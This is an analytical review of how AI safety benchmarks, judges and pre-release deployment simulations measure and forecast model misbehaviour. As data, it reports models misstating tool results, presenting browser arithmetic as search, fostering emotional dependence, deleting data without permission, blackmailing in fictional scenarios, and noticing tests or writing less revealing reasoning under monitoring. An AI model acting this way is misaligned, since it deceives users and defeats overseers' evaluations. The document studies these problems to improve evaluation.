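*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied five benchmarks that all took their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer for classifying replies as harmful or not. The scorer consists of an AI judge and its instructions, scale and pass mark. The study paired every set of prompts with every scorer, making 25 combinations.

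They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three versions with their refusals stripped out, and six popular versions that other people had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answer. Differences between scorers therefore can't come from chance variation in the replies. For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

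| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | A reply that raises ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Clear compliance with a request that breaks the policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

A company could truthfully report that its model gave unsafe replies to 97% or 12% of these prompts. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 15.5 percentage points, and changing the prompts moved it by 9.9 (both are median standard deviations). The scorer mattered more than the prompts for eight of the 13 models, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive because the sample is small.

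A buyer may care only about which model is safer, and at the extremes the rankings were more stable than the rates. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the models deliberately stripped of their refusals were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model's position varied by nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. Few buyers need a benchmark to reject a stripped model, but they do need help choosing between decent models, where the rankings were least stable.

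Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the average was only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking correlated much more strongly with its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than with another benchmark's privacy ranking. For instance, when models were asked how surveillance cameras can expose private information, some scorers treated a substantial explanation as unsafe, while others counted a reply as unsafe only if it gave step-by-step instructions.

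Even for fraud, the correlation between benchmarks was barely higher than 0.81, the correlation between fraud and other harms within one benchmark. The fraud scores of these models probably reflected mostly a general tendency to refuse, which the stripped models lacked altogether.

### A judge that treats two models differently

Using one judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that an attack worked. The rate that testers can expect to measure is:

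measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity here is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmless. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful replies to half of the requests, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. If its sensitivity is 76% and its specificity 84% for the first model, the measured rate of harmful replies is 46%. If they are 90% and 70% for the second, the measured rate is 60%. Equally safe models can therefore appear to differby 14 percentage points, and testing more prompts would make the measured rates more precise without correcting this error.

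Real judges make this kind of error. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers could find such errors by having people check a sample of each model's replies, but few studies report the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

### Mild prompts and repeated tries

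Some prompts in these tests are not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts from a large comparison of attacks. Ten of the prompts were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but they found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, was borderline in seven, and was plainly allowed in two. The comparison had reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented this as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. More likely, the models were right to answer many of the prompts.

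The number of tries also affects an attack's measured success rate. One study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older attack on 31%. But the new attack picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got only one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. They sent the 160 prompts, without any attack, to a small Llama 2 model that had been one of the safest in the earlier comparison. That comparison had reported a rate of 31% with one try. With 50 tries per prompt, at a setting that makes replies more random, the rate was 83%.

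Both ways of counting are reasonable, but in Kane's terms they support different uses. The rate for one try is closer to what an ordinary user will experience, and the rate for many tries to what a determined attacker can achieve. A buyer who compares one company's single-try rate with another's best-of-50 rate will learn very little about either product.

### The same question in another form

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models from February 2026 and fixed most of the analysis before collecting the data. The main study covers 60,112 scored replies. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The change raised the safety score by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2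 came first with multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with open-ended ones.

The two formats also needed different scoring, with a program reading the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge assessing the open ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to measurement, not to a change in how safe the models are. Even so, the gap is a problem for anyone comparing published scores, which rarely come from a single format.

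Companies often build a model into software that divides a task into parts and combines the results. One such setup lowered Opus 4.6's sycophancy score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Across all models and tests, it lowered scores by an average of 7.3 points. A buyer who knew only this average would have expected Llama 4's score to fall.

### Several behaviours in one score

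Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a benchmark score can measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, so the scores barely distinguished the models. Only the fourth set, HarmBench, was still difficult enough to study, with an average pass rate of 67%.

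If HarmBench measures one tendency, a single number for each AI model and the difficulty of each prompt should be enough to predict which prompts the model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. When their error scores are converted to probabilities, the best version with one number per AI model gave the actual results a typical probability of 72%. A version with three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, reached 77%. Using seven numbers, one for each topic, was barely more accurate than using three.

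Copyright differs from the rest of the benchmark, probably because a model can reproduce a song only if it has memorised it, whether or not it would refuse. When the researchers removed the copyright prompts, two numbers still did better than one in every trial, but by only about one percentage point. The overall HarmBench score therefore mixes different things, but without copyright it comes fairly close to measuring a single thing.

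Combining different types of request in one score can create apparent differences between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores differed on 13 individual prompts by more than chance would explain. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three types of request separately, only one prompt still showed such a difference. They don't rule out real differences between the companies, because the separate scores are based on the same prompts and could already reflect those differences.

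The problem is greater when people treat different benchmarks as interchangeable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe, and AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks itself. Of 18 models, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the safest score on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as safe, the lowest share. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

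R-Judge's main score is weak because it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

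Small samples of models can also mislead. Across seven models, good scores on AgentHarm seemed to go with poor scores on recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), an earlier review of 40 benchmarks, also compared four of them on 12 models and found little agreement, according to Wang and colleagues. Tests of different behaviours need not agree, but it is a mistake to treat any one of them as a measure of how safe an agent is.

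### Safety or general ability

An older criticism is that safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one ability score and compared it with safety scores across 26 chat models. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Scores on the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate about as strongly with each other. A developer could therefore raise these safety scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

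Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the benchmarks. On some of the others, more capable models scored as less safe. They were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, with correlations between capability and safety score of −0.28 to −0.43. They were also clearly more sycophantic (−0.67). On tests of dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, where less knowledge counts as safer, the correlations were below −0.8, as expected.

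Later work partly confirms this. Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones in R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for AI models. The share of harmless records they recognised correlated at only 0.16, so the strength of R-Judge's link with general ability depends on which of its figures one uses. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take harmful actions, found only a weak link with general ability.

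Scores on tests of what a model knows or recognises tend to correlate with its general ability, while scores on tests of what it does mostly don't. Ren and colleagues suggested this distinction but warned against relying on it without measuring the correlation. The measured correlation can also change with the choice of models. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between ability and safe behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models, but weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40.

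A safety score that tracks a model's ability might still help predict harm, but a higher score could mean either more harm or less. A more capable model will probably make fewer dangerous mistakes when giving medical advice, but it will also be more useful to criminals.

### Steady scores and accurate forecasts

A score that changes with the judge or the format cannot be a very good forecast, and test theory puts a number on the limit. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between the things tested. If the remaining variation has nothing to do with the outcome, then:

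share of variation in the outcome that the score can explain ≤ reliability

Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks at 0.25. Such a score could account for at most a quarter of the differences between models in later harm, even if the tendency it is meant to measure caused all of them. But with only six models, the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the true limit could be much lower or higher. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an earlier version of the study as showing almost no consistency between benchmarks, a stronger claim than the revised figures support.

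A safety benchmark may predict harm after release despite disagreeing with other benchmarks. Hospitals in different countries use the Apgar scale very differently, yet within one country a low score still goes with a higher risk. Likewise, a developer who used the same prompts, judge and format for every model might find a link between the scores and later harm, even if a rival's benchmark ranked the models differently.

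Steady scores are easy to produce and may be useless on their own. A judge that calls every reply unsafe gives the same result every time and predicts nothing. JailbreakBench's scorer was the steadiest in the crossed experiment, varying by 5.6 percentage points between sets of prompts, but it flags few replies, so its results have less room to vary. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a very consistent pattern in benchmarks of economically useful skills, where a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Even so, tests of the benchmarks' structure and tests of their predictions led to different conclusions.

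The strongest correlation Wang and colleagues found with an outside measure was 0.72, between AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance, after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that AgentHarm measures something real, but only weak evidence about what happens to customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

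## Forecasts checked against real use after release

A developer can find out whether a test predicts real use by writing down a forecast before release, counting what happens afterwards and comparing the two. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposed a modest version, in which a developer tests a model, predicts its results on a different set of tests, and then lets someone run them. A developer who can't predict those results probably can't predict how the model will behave in public use.

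Chan's version still compares tests with other tests. OpenAI has since compared forecasts with real conversations, so its work is the closest equivalent in AI to the follow-up studies of newborns.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. For example, if a student asked for help with a chemistry problem, got an answer, and then asked for a source, the researchers would delete the old model's reply to the second request and see what the new model writes.

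An AI grader then checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forbidden content or bad handling of vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly ways of misleading the user, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. If 25 in 100,000 simulated replies contain hate, the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and count again.

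The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team finalized only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before any member had looked at the outcomes, and reconstructed the earlier ones afterwards.

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two forecasting methods that take less work. One uses OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts, which the company collects from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI publishes the scores with each new model and uses them in release decisions. The other method assumes that every rate will stay the same as with the last model.

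### Predicting the direction of change

The difficult prompts are the study's closest equivalent to an ordinary quick screen. They cover nine of the 20 behaviours across three changes of model, making 27 cases. In each case, the researchers checked whether the test had correctly predicted a rise or fall in the behaviour's frequency.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Difficult prompts right | Simulation right |
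|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Smaller | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |

For the larger changes, which matter most to someone deciding on a release, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as flipping a coin. Three of the six misses were ties. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, while the real rate of extremist content rose, fell and rose again. Excluding these ties, the prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases.

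The two methods disagreed on five of the large changes, and simulation was right each time, but three of those five again involved extremism. Simulation's advantage is probably real, though the evidence for it comes from very few independent cases.

A screen can also predict the direction of a change correctly but be badly wrong about its size. On difficult prompts about non-violent crime, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's replies were unsafe, compared with none of GPT-5.4's. A reader who took this result as a forecast would have expected the problem to disappear, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use.

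Simulation also looks more accurate than it is when forecasts are scored only on the direction of change. The simulated rate of sexual content involving minors rose from 7.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 7.9 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 7.2 to 12.3. The forecast counted as a success because both rates rose.

Simulation was right 12 times in 13 when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5, but only 74% of the time over all 27 cases. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't count on the higher accuracy for a new forecast. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, without mentioning that this figure covers only the larger changes.

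### Predicting the rate itself

Difficult prompts yield a rate only after some statistical conversion, while simulation yields one directly. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
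| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are excellent. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and a developer who had relied on the old rate would have missed the increase. The last forecast, for calculator hacking (using the web browser to do sums while presenting this to the user as a search), is wrong by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

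The forecast was that emotional reliance would fall slightly, but the real rate rose to two and a half times its old level. This miss is easy to overlook because the behaviour has no difficult-prompt test and so is not among the 27 cases. Chan pointed out that underestimating a danger may do more harm than overestimating it, since people act on the reassurance.

To compare the forecasts as a whole, Williams and colleagues used a score that measures how surprising the real counts are if the forecast is right. For a forecast rate p, and K cases of the behaviour in N real replies, it is:

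score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Simulation scored better than the no-change guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (lower is better). A test of whether simulation was better overall gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence that it was. Common behaviours count most towards this score, so the poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened simulation's average more than the one for calculator hacking did. Its good forecast for lying about tools did not quite offset this. Without calculator hacking, simulation's average would still have been slightly worse than the no-change guess's.

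The no-change guess is hard to beat when rates change little. The simulated forecast was closer than that guess for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine.

Two more favourable figures also need to be compared with the no-change guess. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. But some behaviours are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the no-change guess.

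Simulation forecast better than the difficult prompts did, with a better score on six of nine behaviours and a p-value of 0.047. The difficult prompts were a weak comparison, however, because the researchers converted their test scores into rates by fitting a separate line for each behaviour through only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, the clean result led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate.

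### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Because users had sent these messages to the same model, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had imitated the real system perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

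They suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, but only an accurate later forecast can confirm that the fix worked. In April 2026 OpenAI still called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It nevertheless published forecasts for GPT-5.5, including one that about 0.056% of replies would contain harassment before other safeguards act. Anyone with access to the later traffic can check such forecasts.

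Forecasts may also become outdated quickly. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes the instructions it gives its models during that time, which may cause some of this variation.

### When the team fixed its predictions

A forecast is more convincing if its makers could not adjust it to fit the outcome. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

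| Version of the forecasts | Better than no change? | Better than difficult prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | No (p = 0.64) | Not clearly (p = 0.13) |
| April, before seeing outcomes | Not clearly (p = 0.20) | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting errors | No (p = 0.66) | Narrowly (p = 0.047) |

The corrections fixed a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts and a typing error that had made the no-change guess look worse. Both errors had favoured simulation. The team found them after seeing the outcomes, so it says nobody should treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The only forecasts made strictly before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

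The team deserves credit for letting readers see all this, because most safety claims developers make at release include no forecast that could turn out wrong.

### What counted as the outcome

OpenAI predicted how often a grader would object to a reply, and it counted the outcomes between one and three weeks after GPT-5.4's release. It did not predict how many people would be harmed. A reply that encourages emotional dependence might seriously harm one user without affecting another, and the harm could take months to appear.

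The same grader judged the simulated and real replies. This is fair for comparing rates, but if the grader misses a type of bad reply, it misses it in both sets, and the forecast still looks accurate. Some categories also depend on reading the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. If that text reveals less in future models, the forecast and the count from real use could both fall while behaviour stays the same.

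The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products. People may well prefer temporary chats for sensitive questions, so the rates in those chats could be different.

Williams and colleagues also searched the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Their automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their search of real conversations found none. The conclusion assumes that the search catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

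### Whether the model can tell

Another advantage of simulation over ordinary tests is that models rarely recognise it as a test. The researchers showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

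The copy mainly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its success shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked. To find out whether the model was thinking about being tested while it worked, the researchers searched its private reasoning. The model mentioned being under evaluation in 26.8% of runs on a set of 15 tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Most of the mentions in the scheming tests came from a single large test about sabotaging safety research, and in eight of the tests the model never mentioned being evaluated.

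A broader measure is how often a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. GPT-5.2 did so in 62% of runs on the scheming tests and 76% of runs on tests for cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A good result on those tests is therefore weak evidence of what the model does when it isn't thinking about being graded or monitored.

### Coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because the agent may run hundreds of commands that change files or contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra help, a judge trying to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected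 from guessing, when the model also had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks by the company's own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI treats these counts as a signal about use inside the company, since customers' tasks may differ. At release, nobody had yet checked the forecast against real use.

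The models' awareness of testing makes this forecast harder to trust than the earlier ones. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The last comparison is rough because the original work came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

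That check only removes awareness that a model states. OpenAI also used the model's reasoning to decide what to flag, and found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, so some of the drop from 73 to 34 could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

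### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, in place of ChatGPT's private conversations, which they cannot replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours in those replies with the models' rates in real use.

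The forecasts were rough but useful. Behaviours that were common in the WildChat replies tended to be common in real use, with a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time.

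WildChat works worst for behaviours that involve tools or long tasks, which is unsurprising because two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which involve tools or long tasks, unless they handled near-zero rates differently when calculating the two figures.

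Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging misalignment using its own criteria. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. OpenAI has no access to its rivals' real traffic, so this result shows agreement between two tests, not between a test and real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may be picking up ordinary quality problems, such as made-up facts, more than the serious dangers Petri is meant to find. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

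### Behaviours too rare to appear

Simulation can only detect failures that occur in the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would appear in about one in ten simulations of a million conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day across the 2.5 billion messages that people were sending ChatGPT daily in mid-2025. The company therefore regards simulation as an addition to red-team tests, not a replacement.

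A developer can use the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate the risk from more prompts than were tested. If p is the chance that the worst prompt draws a harmful reply, the method assumes that −ln(p) shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries. Then −ln(p) has gone from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should draw a harmful reply about 2% of the time. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten worst prompts in the test.

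Researchers tested a forecasting method on several Claude models, using AI-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

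The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Most of these larger errors probably involve very small probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

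The "deployment" in this study was a larger batch of similar prompts. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and the researchers did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when that happens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has the same limitation. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But the set contains only 309 requests, each in 25 wordings. If the split was random, nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first, which makes the problem much easier than forecasting what users will ask after release.

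## Trials with human users and reports of failures after release

A forecast of how often a chatbot will give bad replies leaves out how people use the chatbot. Someone may ignore good advice, or describe a symptom too vaguely for the chatbot to recognise it. Researchers can measure the effect of such behaviour in a randomised trial, where they give an AI model to some people but not others and compare how the two groups do. If they also test the model on its own, they can see how far its score was from the result with people.

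### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a short medical scenario, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and imagined facing it at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

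The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
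| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The three groups with a chatbot each named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. All four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with 43% of answers correct overall. All four also tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

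The drop from about 95% to under 35% happened in two stages. About 26 points were lost because the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, although it nearly always did when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 participants had left out important information in their first message, and only seven of them added more symptoms later.

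Accuracy fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right, so participants were not simply ignoring good advice. Of the conditions they finally listed, 38.7% were right, hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

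The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. For one, they took 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models nearly always scored higher on these questions than participants scored on the scenarios with the same model's help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of participants got that scenario right.

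The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the participants' results across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, so the exam could not predict which medical problems would go badly for users. But a health service choosing a chatbot wants to know whether models with higher exam scores help patients more, and a trial of three models can hardly show that.

In the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. Their success in naming conditions had no visible relationship with the real participants' success, and the relationship was weak for choosing a course of action. Both comparisons used only ten scenarios, and their margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest relationship.

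OpenAI's deployment simulation gave more useful forecasts, probably in part because it replays messages from real users. An invented patient given the whole scenario will probably report it more fully than a worried person would. OpenAI was also predicting only what the model would write, which leaves out the second stage, where the participants in this trial lost the most.

The trial took place in autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25. A newer chatbot that asked more questions might lose much less in the first stage. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too.

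Doctors also have trouble benefiting from a model's knowledge. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 doctors, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Bean and colleagues cite a similar study of radiologists, who read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it and did worse either way than the AI alone.

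These studies support the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. They show that a model's score can be far higher than the results people get with its help. But each study tested too few models to show that the scores rank models in the wrong order. A benchmark that always overstates real-world results could still help a buyer choose between two products.

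### Beginners in a laboratory

Developers have the opposite worry about dangerous knowledge, that a model with a high score in biology will help a beginner make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much practical help such models gave. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

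The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the funders and could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

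The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it.

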